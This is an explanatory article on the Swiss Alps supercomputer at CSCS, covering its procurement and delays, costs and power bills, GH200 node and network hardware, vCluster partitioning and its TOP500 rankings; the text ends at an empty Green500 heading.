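# The Alps supercomputer in Lugano: purchase, hardware, TOP500 rank and capacity for AI

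## How Alps was bought, installed and paid for

Alps is the main computer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which the federal university ETH Zurich runs in Lugano. Scientists in Switzerland and abroad use it to simulate the climate, materials and galaxies and to train AI models. The national weather service, MeteoSwiss, uses it to compute its forecasts. CSCS installed the first cabinets in 2020, and full production began in January 2025.

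A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single problem. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. Each node computes its own patch of the grid and swaps the values at the edges with its neighbours, repeatedly for each simulated hour. The nodes contain two kinds of processor. A CPU has a few dozen powerful cores and suits varied, step-by-step work. A GPU has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits both physical simulation and neural networks because both consist largely of arithmetic on big tables of numbers. Most of Alps consists of 10,752 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each of which joins one CPU to one GPU.

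The usual measure of speed is the flop/s, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers per second. A petaflop/s is 10^15 of these and an exaflop/s is 10^18. Scientific simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers (FP64), which carry about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors pile up over millions of steps. AI training tolerates less precision and mostly uses BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits that the hardware processes much faster. CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* therefore gives two very different speeds for Alps, 434.9 petaflop/s measured on an FP64 test and 10 exaflop/s in BF16. The second figure is 23 times the first, so it matters which format an "exaflop" figure for Alps refers to.

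CSCS opened in 1991 with Adula, which reached 5.5 gigaflop/s, about half the power of a modern smartphone according to Russo (2024). The FP64 speed of Alps is some 79 million times higher. The direct predecessor of Alps was Piz Daint, a Cray machine that CSCS installed in 2012 and extended several times. Cray announced a $32 million contract for one extension in 2013 (R&D World, *Cray Awarded $32 Mill to Upgrade Swiss National Supercomputing Center System*, 2013). The upgrade of late 2016, which raised the peak from seven petaflop/s to more than 25, cost ETH Zurich about CHF 40 million, according to a fact sheet in a CSCS slide deck for visitors (VandeVondele, *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)*, 2025).

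### From peer review to order

Alps goes back to a 2015 peer review of CSCS, as the centre's director, Thomas Schulthess, recounts in the Computer Weekly interview *The story behind Alps, Europe’s second largest computer*. The reviewers praised Piz Daint but told CSCS that it now had to deal with data and complex workflows. A classical supercomputer offers all its users the same software environment, and they adapt their programs to it. That works for a large simulation but less well for a laboratory that wants to pull in measurements from an instrument, process them and feed the results to its own users around the clock.

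The review therefore pointed more to a change in how the centre ran its machines than to a need for raw speed. At the time, Cray was rebuilding its management software as a set of small independent services, as commercial cloud providers do. Such software lets an operator divide one physical machine into partitions, which CSCS calls vClusters, and give each its own environment. CSCS ran the tender around 2018 to 2019, and Cray won. HPE then bought Cray in 2019, which is why the machine is called an HPE Cray EX. Schulthess dates the order to 2020 in the slides by VandeVondele.

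No award notice stating the contract's value has been found, and CSCS does not give the figure in its press releases, brochures or accounts. Schulthess does not name the losing bidders in the interview.

CSCS chose the processors after it had chosen Cray. It weighed Nvidia against AMD and, as Schulthess told Computer Weekly, "in the end, we went for both." The node list published by CSCS has 2,688 nodes with four Nvidia GH200 superchips each and 128 nodes with four AMD MI300A accelerators each, so Nvidia's superchips outnumber their closest AMD counterpart by 21 to one. Smaller groups of nodes have older accelerators from both firms, including 24 nodes of the type used in LUMI, a large European supercomputer in Finland. Another 1,024 nodes have AMD CPUs and no accelerators. Schulthess said CSCS mixed hardware because different workloads run best on different types, and people who write scientific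 software need to try it on all of them.

### Installation and delay

In October 2020 CSCS installed the first cabinets, which held 1,024 CPU nodes with two 64-core AMD processors each. Their combined peak was 4.7 petaflop/s, less than a fifth of Piz Daint's, so they did not yet replace it.

On 12 April 2021, CSCS (2021) announced the main part of Alps jointly with HPE and Nvidia. Alps would use Nvidia's new Grace processor, and the partners expected it to come online in 2023 and be the most powerful AI-capable supercomputer in the world. Nvidia presented Grace to the public the same day, so CSCS had placed its order before the processor that Alps now mainly uses was on sale. DCD's *Switzerland's CSCS to replace Piz Daint supercomputer with new software-defined Cray system* gave an early timetable, with installation at the end of 2022 and Piz Daint fully replaced by April 2023.

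Neither date was met. A later DCD article, *CSCS extends its Alps supercomputer infrastructure across Switzerland*, put the start in the first quarter of 2024, and CSCS's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* put it in spring 2024. The DCD article listed about 5,000 Grace Hopper modules, while the CSCS one listed more than 10,000 GPUs. It is unclear whether CSCS enlarged its order or DCD had an incomplete count.

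CSCS added most of the disk storage in 2023 and installed the superchips in steps between January and June 2024. By August the machine could run as a whole, and a research group at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a federal laboratory, used all of it for a single 20-hour computation, according to PSI's *Merlin-7*. Regular operation in the final configuration began in January 2025, 21 months after the April 2023 target for replacing Piz Daint and between one and two years later than the looser promise of "2023".

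The installation history from CSCS lists the steps but does not explain the delay. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of technology who visited the centre in June 2021, wrote in *The Evolution of Computing Power in Switzerland* that completion would take until 2022 or 2023 because the machine was "not yet fully developed". This explains the long original schedule but not the later overrun. Schulthess later said that the cloud-style management software turned out to be "much more difficult than anybody predicted", but he did not tie this to a particular missed date. Dependence on a new Nvidia product probably also contributed, since DCD expected Alps to be the first system to use the Grace Hopper superchip, but no one at CSCS has publicly given that as the cause.

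Alps was inaugurated on 14 September 2024, between installation and full production. Federal Councillor Guy Parmelin, whose department covers economic affairs, education and research, spoke at the event, as did Michael Hengartner, president of the ETH Board, and Christoph Appenzeller, director of MeteoSwiss. In the afternoon more than 1,200 members of the public toured the building. ETH Zurich's press release, *New research infrastructure* (2024), promised a maximum performance "in the order of half an exaflop" at full expansion, with exact figures to follow in November. At the time, Alps ranked sixth in the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers, based on a partial installation. Andreas Krause, head of ETH Zurich's AI Centre, spoke of training complex AI models for medicine and climate research. MeteoSwiss had already moved to a finer-grained forecasting model that better captures the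 country's mountains and valleys.

### What the machine cost

Since there is no public contract price, several other sums have come to stand in for one, and they measure different things.

The figure that looks most like a price is an investment of about CHF 100 million, given in Wikipedia's *Alps (supercomputer)*. No primary source for it has turned up. The article's other figures also call for some caution, because it pairs Alps's June 2025 rank with a speed of 270 petaflop/s, while the TOP500 entry for that date lists 434.9.

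CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* does allow a rough check of Wikipedia's figure. It lists investments for the whole centre of CHF 12.6 million in 2022, 35.8 million in 2023, 63.3 million in 2024 and 21.7 million in 2025. The disks and superchips arrived in 2023 and 2024, when investments totalled CHF 99.1 million. This is very close to Wikipedia's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The series leaves out whatever CSCS paid in 2020 and 2021, including for the first cabinets, and it includes spending on other things. In 2025, about a fifth of the investment went to items other than storage and computing hardware. CHF 100 million is therefore a believable order of magnitude for Alps, but not a documented price.

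The national roadmap for research infrastructures by the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research (2019) gives a larger figure, CHF 174 million. This was the planned cost for 2021 to 2024 of HPCN-24, ETH Zurich's programme to develop its high-performance computing and networks, and CHF 162 million of it was to come from federal funds. It should not be quoted as the price of Alps, because it includes operating costs as well as investment and predates the order. HPCN-24 made up 42% of the planned cost of the seven projects on the roadmap's priority list.

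In his January 2025 slides, Schulthess wrote that Alps would cost CHF 400 million if CSCS had not placed the order in 2020. Compared with the CHF 100 million, that would mean the centre paid a quarter of the later price, or roughly CHF 9,300 per superchip instead of CHF 37,200, with the network, storage and everything else spread over the 10,752 superchips. An early order may well have saved a great deal, as demand for AI chips rose sharply in the years between. But the estimate is the buyer's own, and it appears on a single line of a slide without a calculation. If CSCS enlarged the order after 2020, some of the hardware may also not have come at 2020 prices.

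Running costs are better documented. A primary source, CSCS's brochure *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2024), gives the operating budget for 2024 as CHF 37 million, a figure Wikipedia also cites. This budget covers all of CSCS, including its 127 employees, its building and its other systems. CSCS also has an annual investment budget of CHF 20 million, and CHF 3 million for PASC, a programme that develops scientific software. It may carry the investment budget over from one year to the next, which is how it could invest CHF 63.3 million in 2024.

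### The electricity bill

At the inauguration, Schulthess estimated that keeping Alps running would cost CHF 15–20 million. Euronews' *Switzerland unveils new supercomputer 'Alps,' already ranked sixth in the world* reported this in a passage about high power consumption and converted it to €15–21 million. ITPro's *Swiss supercomputer Alps comes online, aimed at complex AI development* presented the sum as an annual power bill of 15 to 21 million Swiss francs. The upper end seems to be the euro figure mislabelled as francs.

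The currency slip is minor, and Schulthess's own slides from four months later suggest that the sum is at least close to a power bill. In them he forecast 90 gigawatt-hours of electricity for 2025 at a cost of CHF 20.7 million, or CHF 230 per megawatt-hour (MWh). That is an average draw of 10.3 megawatts (MW) over the year. The slides list the power envelope of Alps, the most it should draw, as 10 MW, and the centre's whole supply is 11 MW, so the forecast assumed nearly full load around the clock.

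The actual bill was half as large. In its 2025 accounts, CSCS reports energy costs of CHF 10.3 million for the entire centre, but does not state there how much electricity that bought. If consumption did reach 90 gigawatt-hours, the average price was about CHF 115 per MWh. If the price was CHF 230 as forecast, consumption was only about 45 gigawatt-hours. The actual price and consumption could lie anywhere between these figures, but either way the "15 to 20 million" still cited as Alps' power bill was too high for its first full year.

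From 2029 the price should be lower. ETH Zurich has awarded the supply for 2029 to 2033 to EWZ, the utility of the city of Zurich, which prevailed over four other bids with an offer of CHF 76.6 per MWh, according to Inside IT's *Nach 16 Jahren* (2026). At the full 10 MW the calculation is:

- 10 MW × 8,760 hours = 87,600 MWh a year
- 87,600 MWh × CHF 76.6 = about CHF 6.7 million a year

Real consumption should be lower. Alps drew 7.1 MW during the TOP500 test, which puts a heavy load on the hardware, and a year at that level would cost about CHF 4.8 million. However, it is unclear whether the CHF 76.6 includes grid charges. Large Swiss customers usually pay those separately to the local network operator, so the full bill will probably exceed both estimates. The CHF 115 and CHF 230 above may include grid charges, so they are not directly comparable with the new price.

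### The cost of a GPU-hour

Computing centres measure and price computing time in GPU-hours, here one superchip running for one hour. With 10,752 superchips and 8,760 hours in a year, Alps can supply at most 94.2 million GPU-hours a year, or 471 million over five years. If the investment was CHF 100 million and the machine lasts five years, the hardware costs CHF 0.21 per GPU-hour. Running costs add to this, by an amount that depends on which of the figures above is used.

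| Running cost per year | What it covers | Added per GPU-hour | Total with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHF 10.3 million | Energy for all of CSCS, 2025 accounts | CHF 0.11 | CHF 0.32 |
| CHF 15 million | Schulthess's estimate for Alps, lower end | CHF 0.16 | CHF 0.37 |
| CHF 20 million | Schulthess's estimate for Alps, upper end | CHF 0.21 | CHF 0.42 |
| CHF 37 million | Operating budget of all of CSCS, 2024 | CHF 0.39 | CHF 0.61 |

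(The totals come from unrounded values, so the last digit can differ from the sum of the rounded ones.)

CHF 0.37 to 0.61 is probably the fairest range to quote. The first row leaves out staff and maintenance, while the last includes all of the centre's costs, even for services that have little to do with the superchips. All four rows assume that every superchip is busy every hour for five years, which no machine achieves. At 80% use, each figure rises by a quarter and the range becomes CHF 0.46 to 0.76.

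The result is most sensitive to the purchase price, which is the least certain input. At Schulthess's hypothetical CHF 400 million, the hardware alone would cost CHF 0.85 per GPU-hour. Using Alps for seven years instead of five would lower the hardware share from CHF 0.21 to CHF 0.15 per GPU-hour. Piz Daint served for about twelve years, though it received new processors during that time.

### Who pays, and who may use it

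Most of the money is federal. The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation funds the ETH Domain, which in turn funds Alps. The Domain consists of the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne and four national laboratories, and the ETH Board governs it. In 2025 CSCS took in CHF 65.6 million, including 29.3 million from ETH Zurich and 23 million from the ETH Board. MeteoSwiss pays for its part of the machine from its own funds, and CSCS has to keep the two accounts separate.

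Schulthess puts third-party money at around 20%, which matches the 2025 accounts (CHF 13.3 million, or 20.3% of income). This sum includes public money. The State Secretariat itself provided CHF 4.5 million of it for two specific projects, one of them the Swiss share in LUMI. Without that contribution, the proportion drops to about 13%, which still includes research grants and payments from other public bodies.

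Researchers in Switzerland and abroad pay nothing for time they win through the centre's peer-reviewed programme. CSCS cannot allow commercial activities on its infrastructure, Schulthess told Computer Weekly, because even a customer who paid the full cost of its computing time would profit from a publicly subsidised facility. He said "subsidies don't scale", because each additional customer would need more of them. A firm therefore cannot rent GPU-hours there for its own product. The centre's current brochure, *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026), seems to contradict this by listing users from industry and the private sector among those with access. The two statements are consistent if industry access means joint research, which Schulthess does allow, provided the company covers the costs of the collaboration.

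## How the hardware works, from one chip to the whole machine

Each GH200 superchip has a CPU called Grace and a GPU called Hopper. Grace has 72 cores from the Arm family, which is also used in most phones. Hopper has 132 larger units called streaming multiprocessors, each of which can run up to 2,048 threads of calculation at once. These cores and multiprocessors are parts of one CPU and one GPU, though Wikipedia lists them as 72 CPUs and 132 GPUs.

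### One superchip, two memories

Each of the two processors has its own memory. Grace has 128 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power type also common in laptops, and Hopper has 96 GB of HBM3, which sits in stacks right beside the processor. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) gives a top speed of 500 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for Grace's memory and about 4,000 GB/s for Hopper's. Data that the GPU needs constantly therefore belongs in Hopper's memory.

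A link called NVLink-C2C joins the two halves at 450 GB/s in each direction, often quoted as a combined 900 GB/s. The link is about seven times as fast as PCIe 5, the standard connection between a CPU and a GPU. Its speed in each direction is close to the full speed of Grace's own memory, so Hopper can read that memory almost as fast as Grace can.

The link is also cache-coherent. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast caches, and the hardware ensures that neither uses a copy the other has since changed. Grace and Hopper share one table of memory addresses, so the CPU and GPU on a GH200 can work on the same data in place. On an older machine, the programmer has to copy data to the GPU, start the calculation and copy the results back. The GPU can also use a dataset larger than its own 96 GB by fetching small pieces of it from Grace's memory as needed.

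Shared memory makes programs easier to write, but it does not make distant memory fast. Khalilov and colleagues measured this on an early-access part of Alps, before the machine went into production. Hopper read from Grace's memory at 93% of the link's theoretical speed, but Grace read from Hopper's memory at only 53%. They then had one Hopper multiply pairs of 4 GB matrices and varied which memory held them. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation of neural networks and many simulations. The results below are in teraflop/s (10^12 flop/s). FP16 is a 16-bit number format, like BF16.

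| Location of the two matrices | FP16 | FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| Both in Hopper's own HBM3 | 612 | 58.4 |
| First in HBM3, second in Grace's memory | 59.2 | 13.2 |
| Both in Grace's memory | 36.4 | 4.4 |
| Both in the HBM3 of another superchip in the node | 14.9 | 1.3 |

Moving a single matrix to the other side of the superchip cut the FP16 speed to about a tenth, because the GPU does 16-bit arithmetic so quickly that it spends most of its time waiting for data. The slowdown was smaller when the same team had language models generate text, so the table is closer to a worst case than to a typical program.

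The operating system can also use the shared memory, which caused trouble early on. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in free memory, and on Alps some of these copies ended up in the HBM3 and stayed there. The workaround, described in *A Journey to Provide GH200* (Klein, Schulthess and colleagues, 2025), was to check before each job that the program could claim at least 90% of the GPU's memory. A later Nvidia driver fixed the fault.

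### Node, blade and cabinet

Four superchips make up a node. Each Hopper has 18 NVLink connections, six to each of the other three Hoppers. Each connection carries 25 GB/s per direction, so any pair can exchange 150 GB/s in each direction. The four Grace CPUs have a separate set of links. The operating system manages the node as a single computer with 288 CPU cores, four GPUs and 896 GB of memory. But a program that treats all 896 GB as equally fast will run slowly, as the last row of the table shows. Khalilov and colleagues advise programmers to think of the node as four separate superchips.

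Two nodes fit on one blade, a flat tray that HPE sells as the Cray EX254n. Blades slide into a chassis, and eight chassis fill a cabinet. According to CSCS's *Alps Hardware*, each chassis has room for eight blades but holds only seven, because the cabinet has a fixed power limit and fewer blades leave more power for each GPU. CSCS had first planned for 21 cabinets. It changed to 24 after a visit to the factory in November 2023, where its engineers looked at how much power the finished hardware drew, as Klein and colleagues recount. The number of blades stays the same either way:

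- 21 cabinets × 8 chassis × 8 blades = 1,344 blades
- 24 cabinets × 8 chassis × 7 blades = 1,344 blades

The 1,344 blades hold two nodes each, and each node has four superchips, for a total of 2,688 nodes and 10,752 superchips. The order had apparently reached its final size by the end of 2023, before the first blades arrived.

A cabinet's power supplies can deliver at most 300 or 360 kilowatts, depending on the model. A cabinet with 448 superchips can therefore supply each one with 670 or 800 watts, a seventh more than a full cabinet could. The cabinets have no fans. Liquid flows through the blades and carries the heat to a distribution unit, and CSCS cools this circuit with water from Lake Lugano.

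### The network between the nodes

Data travels between nodes over Slingshot-11, HPE's version of Ethernet for supercomputers. Each superchip has its own network adapter with a speed of 200 gigabits per second, or 25 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the unit usually used for memory speeds. A node has four adapters, so it can send 800 gigabits per second, four times the speed between nodes given by Wikipedia.

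The switches that connect the adapters have 64 ports each. On Alps, 16 ports lead to adapters, 31 to the other switches in the same group and 17 to switches in other groups. In this layout, called a dragonfly, every switch has a direct cable to every other switch in its group, and every group has direct cables to every other group. A message therefore needs at most three steps between switches: to the switch with the right outgoing cable, to the other group, and to the destination's switch. A group has room for 512 adapters. On Alps, a group is probably one cabinet, with 448 adapters, because a team that reserved three groups in 2026 received 1,320 superchips after setting aside faulty nodes, and three cabinets hold 1,344.

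The dragonfly network uses fewer long cables, but many jobs have to share them. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Slingshot Interconnect* (De Sensi, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2020) explains how the switches handle this. Before a switch sends a packet, it compares the load on up to four routes and may choose a longer one that is less busy. Choosing another route does not help when many nodes send to the same receiver, because all routes end at the same switch. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (Piarulli, Faltelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this case incast. To handle it, Slingshot tracks the packets between every pair of endpoints and slows down only the senders that cause the congestion.

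De Sensi, Pichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication*, tested how well this works in practice by comparing Alps with LUMI, which also uses Slingshot, and with Leonardo, an Italian machine with Nvidia's InfiniBand network. Two GPUs on the same switch reached 95% of the theoretical speed on all three machines. Placing them in different groups reduced the speed by 1% on Alps and LUMI but by 17% on Leonardo, mostly because of traffic from other jobs. With 1,024 GPUs, such traffic halved the speed of one common operation on Leonardo. The team did not repeat this larger test on Alps. It based its view that other jobs hardly disturb Slingshot on the small loss between groups and on earlier work.

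Software affected communication speed on Alps more than distance did. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, performed poorly with its default settings. Changing one setting made an operation that sums numbers across all GPUs up to six times faster, and changing a second tripled its speed again. NCCL was faster than MPI, the older standard of scientific computing, when many GPUs exchanged data together, but MPI was up to three times faster for large transfers between two nodes. One NCCL test got stuck on 512 or more superchips. Alps was still under construction at the time, so these results reflect the state of its software in 2024 more than what the network can do.

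### What this means for a program

A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored in BF16 at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 GB. The time needed to move it once depends on the path:

| Path | Speed in one direction | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Between Grace and Hopper (NVLink-C2C) | 450 GB/s | 0.3 s |
| Between two superchips in a node | 150 GB/s | 0.9 s |
| Through all four adapters of a node | 100 GB/s | 1.4 s |
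| Through one network adapter | 25 GB/s | 5.6 s |

These are theoretical minimums. At the 95% that De Sensi and colleagues measured, the last figure would be 5.9 seconds. The model would not fit into the 96 GB of a single GPU, so it has to be spread over at least two.

Data moves between two superchips six times more slowly when they are in different nodes than when they share one. The gap is larger for a superchip that exchanges data with all its neighbours at once, because it has 450 GB/s to the rest of its node and 25 GB/s to the rest of the machine, a ratio of 18 to one. A program should therefore keep frequent, large exchanges inside the node and send as little as possible between nodes. Weather models largely do this already, since their nodes exchange only the values at the edges of the areas they compute.

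AI training can be divided among GPUs in several ways. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer and combine their results at every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers and passes only its output to the next group. In data parallelism, each group has a complete copy of the model, trains it on different text and combines its corrections with those of the other groups once per step. Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication, so it is best kept within a node. The team that trained the Swiss language model Apertus on Alps therefore limited it to the four GPUs of one node (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*).

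In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of parallelism method affects training efficiency on Alps and three other supercomputers. With data parallelism alone, each doubling of the number of GPUs lowered efficiency by 10 to 30%, in some cases to below 50% at 64 GPUs. Combinations of the methods mostly stayed above 80%, as did a variant that divides the model's parameters among eight GPUs and fetches them while the GPUs are still calculating. This variant spent less than 10% of its time on communication.

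The benchmark sends real messages but replaces the calculations with pauses as long as the calculations would take on ideal hardware. In a check on one LUMI node, real training software took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. Most of the extra time goes into work other than communication, so the benchmark probably exaggerates the losses. The ranking of the methods should be more reliable than the percentages.

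### Memory totals and the other parts

The memory of the main part of Alps follows from the number of superchips:

- 10,752 × 96 GB of HBM3 = about 1.03 petabytes (PB)
- 10,752 × 128 GB of LPDDR5X = about 1.38 PB

Together that is 2.41 PB. Wikipedia's article gives 144 terabytes, which cannot be right for this machine because that is enough for only 643 superchips, or 6% of the total. The article's count of 1,305,600 processor cores is also too low. At 72 CPU cores and 132 GPU units per superchip, it corresponds to exactly 6,400 superchips, so it probably dates from the partial installation of early 2024.

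The rest of Alps is much smaller. The CPU-only AMD Rome nodes from 2020 have 256 or 512 GB of memory each and run programs that cannot use a GPU. Another 144 nodes each have four Nvidia A100 GPUs, the generation before Hopper. The LUMI-type nodes use AMD's MI250X GPUs. AMD's newer MI300A integrates the CPU and GPU more closely than the GH200 does, putting both in one package with shared physical memory, 512 GB per node.

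All nodes share the storage. The largest part is a 100 PB disk system with 8,480 drives and a speed of one terabyte per second. At that speed, saving the entire memory of the superchips would take 40 minutes. CSCS also lists 10 PB of older disks, 6 PB of faster solid-state storage and two tape libraries of 130 PB each. Parts of Alps are outside Lugano. A site at EPFL in Lausanne can take over the weather forecast if Lugano fails, PSI houses archive tapes, and a link to Bologna gives access to the data of the European weather centre ECMWF.

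### One machine, many clusters

Most users never see Alps as a whole. They log in to one vCluster, and to them it looks like a separate supercomputer. Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess (2025), in *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure*, describe three layers:

1. **Infrastructure.** Staff give each node a label, such as "daint". The management software starts all nodes with that label and loads a minimal operating system. Where tenants need separation, the network switches block traffic between their nodes.
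2. **Services.** A text file of around 100 lines lists the 10 to 20 services the cluster needs, such as a job scheduler and access to storage, each with a version number. An automatic process first builds a small test copy of the cluster and then installs the services on the real one.
3. **User environments.** Researchers choose a ready-made set of programming tools or bring their own software in a container, a package that includes everything a program needs to run.

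A vCluster consists of whole physical nodes, so its programs run directly on the hardware. Commercial clouds usually divide a computer into virtual machines, which slows programs somewhat.

Staff move a node from one vCluster to another by changing its label, and the node then receives the new cluster's services automatically. Coles and colleagues note that someone still has to start this by hand, but CSCS uses it on a large scale. In spring 2025, Martinasso and colleagues put the machine-learning platform at about 1,300 GH200 nodes, the general research platform at about 600 and the climate platform at about 500. CSCS's user documentation has quite different numbers for the last two. *Daint* lists 1,022 nodes for the main research cluster and *Santis* lists 302 for the climate cluster, so any figure for the AI share of Alps needs a date.

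MeteoSwiss has two vClusters, one for the daily forecast and one for development, and CSCS guarantees their availability by contract. They use about 100 of the A100 nodes, so the national weather forecast does not run on the GH200 superchips. Because text files define the clusters, CSCS can rebuild them on other hardware in an emergency.

PSI has more control. It configures and restarts its own nodes and manages its own users, and in the summer of 2025 it became the first customer to use Alps this way (Russo, 2025). The institute runs large X-ray and neutron sources whose measurements need immediate processing. An upgrade to one of them will produce up to 40 times as much data, and PSI's own computing centre had reached its limits, as Martinasso (2025) explains in *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) with Strong Tenant Separation on a Supercomputer*. Constructing a new building or renting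 hundreds of nodes from a commercial cloud would have been slow and expensive.

On Piz Daint, an update to the shared software stopped the whole machine for hours or days, and researchers often had to rebuild and retest their programs afterwards. On Alps, CSCS can update one vCluster without changing the others. This matters most for AI researchers, whose tools change quickly. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* that these researchers also mostly bring their own containers.

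Dividing Alps into vClusters makes it more complex to run. About 100 engineers in 11 teams look after the system. Martinasso and colleagues acknowledge that small vClusters can be expensive to maintain and that faults are harder to trace through so many layers. The vClusters are also not fully separate. Most still share the large disk system, so one group's heavy use can slow down another's job. A job can only be as large as its vCluster. With 1,300 nodes, the machine-learning platform had 5,200 superchips, just under half of the 10,752 in Alps. Using all of them for a single training run would mean first taking nodes away from climate researchers, which the operator of a uniform AI cluster would not have to do.

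## What the TOP500 place measures and how it has changed

The speed that most sources quote for Alps, 434.9 petaflop/s, comes from a test run on nearly all the superchips at once, regardless of their division into vClusters. The TOP500 ranks the world's supercomputers by this test. Its organisers have published a new edition every June and November since 1993. Owners who want a place run the test themselves and submit the result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as simply the 500 machines that "happened to submit benchmark results".

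### The test and its two speeds

In the High Performance Linpack (HPL) test, a machine solves a large system of linear equations in FP64. The system is dense, which means every unknown appears in every equation. The program eliminates the unknowns one by one, as pupils do by hand with two or three equations, and then works backwards to the solution. This takes about ⅔n³ operations for n equations. Dividing that number by the running time gives Rmax, the measured speed that determines the rank.

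Owners choose n themselves. They usually take the largest system that fits in memory, because the arithmetic grows with the cube of n and the data only with its square. The larger the system, the more work the processors have for each number they fetch. A run with ten million equations would look like this on Alps:

- 10⁷ × 10⁷ coefficients × 8 bytes = 800 terabytes, about three quarters of the HBM3 in the machine
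- ⅔ × (10⁷)³ = 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations
- 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations ÷ 434.9 petaflop/s = about 26 minutes

Most of these operations come from multiplying large matrices that are already in the GPU's own memory, which is what a GH200 superchip does fastest. HPL is therefore a favourable test, and few scientific programs run nearly as fast.

The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical maximum speed of the hardware used in the test. Owners calculate it rather than measure it, multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per clock cycle and by the clock speed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists an Rpeak of 574.8 petaflop/s for Alps.

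### Six editions, two scores

| Edition | Rank of Alps | Rmax (petaflop/s) | New machines ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 6th | 270.0 | – |
| November 2024 | 7th | 434.9 | El Capitan, HPC6 |
| June 2025 | 8th | 434.9 | JUPITER Booster |
| November 2025 | 8th | 434.9 | none |
| June 2026 | 10th | 434.9 | LineShine, HPC7 |
| November 2026 | 10th | 434.9 | none |

Alps ranked eighth in both June and November 2025. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* reports that it stayed eighth in November, and *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025) reports that all of the top ten kept their June positions. Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) confirms that Alps is tenth in the latest edition and that its score is unchanged.

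Alps lost a place in November 2024 even though its score had just risen by 61%. It passed the Finnish machine LUMI, but two new machines entered above both of them: El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, and HPC6, which belongs to the Italian oil company Eni. The German JUPITER Booster, built from the same GH200 superchips as Alps, entered above it in June 2025. LineShine in Shenzhen, which went straight to first place, and Eni's HPC7 did the same in June 2026. In total, five new machines have entered above Alps and it has overtaken one, so it has dropped from sixth to tenth.

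CSCS's score for Alps has stayed the same for five editions of the list in a row, so the machine's falling rank is not a sign that it has slowed. An owner has no reason to repeat the test unless the hardware or software has improved. JUPITER's owners did repeat it and raised their score from 793.4 petaflop/s to exactly 1,000 in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), but this did not change the order of the list.

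Alps ranked sixth in the world when it was inaugurated in September 2024, but that rank was out of date about two months later. Giving it as the current rank is another common error.

The ranks also don't show how far apart the machines are in speed. In November 2026 Alps, in tenth place, was 1.6% slower than the Japanese machine Fugaku in ninth and 15% faster than LUMI in eleventh, while LineShine was five times as fast as Alps. JUPITER in fifth place had 1,000 petaflop/s and HPC7 in sixth had 571.5, so HPC7 was much closer in speed to Alps than to JUPITER.

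### How much of Alps took the test

The TOP500 does not list the number of superchips, but its core counts allow a calculation. It appears to count each GH200 as 204 cores, namely the 72 CPU cores of Grace plus the 132 streaming multiprocessors of Hopper. The core counts of all the other GH200 machines in the June 2026 highlights divide evenly by 204 as well, from the 13,056 cores of a small French system (64 superchips) to JUPITER's 4,801,344 (23,536 superchips). For Alps the result is:

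| | June 2024 | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores on the list | 1,305,600 | 2,121,600 |
| Superchips (cores ÷ 204) | 6,400 | 10,400 |
| Share of the final 10,752 | 60% | 97% |
| Rmax per superchip | 42.2 teraflop/s | 41.8 teraflop/s |

The speed per superchip hardly changed, so the rise from 270 to 434.9 petaflop/s came from adding hardware. 박 (2026) reports in *슈퍼컴 6호기 한강 실측성능 전세계 12위 올라* that Hangang, South Korea's latest national supercomputer, has 8,496 GPUs and reached 342.6 petaflop/s. Hangang also uses GH200 superchips, so its speed is 40.3 teraflop/s per superchip. Its GPU count comes from the operator rather than from dividing a core count, which makes the figure of about 42 teraflop/s for Alps more credible.

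The second run left out 352 of the 10,752 superchips, or 88 nodes. CSCS may have been repairing some of them or using them for other work. An operator also has good reason to leave out nodes that might fail, because HPL needs every participating node to work without a fault until the end. If all the superchips had taken part at the same speed, Alps would have reached about 450 petaflop/s and would now be ninth, just ahead of Fugaku at 442. The listed 434.9 petaflop/s covers only the GH200 part of the machine and excludes the CPU nodes and older accelerators.

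Alps's measured performance is 13% below the half an exaflop that ETH Zurich promised at the inauguration, and its theoretical performance is 15% above it. The press release did not specify which it meant, so either could count as fulfilling the promise. The measured figure, 0.43 exaflop/s, is the appropriate one for comparing Alps with other machines.

Alps has an efficiency (Rmax divided by Rpeak) of 76%, the fifth-highest among the top ten machines, which range from 51% for the American Aurora to 82% for Fugaku. Small differences in this ratio mean little, because Rpeak depends on the clock speed that the owner assumes. The Rpeak of Alps works out to 55.3 teraflop/s per superchip, but Khalilov and colleagues measured 58.4 teraflop/s in matrix multiplications on a single Hopper GPU.

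### Energy efficiency and the Green500

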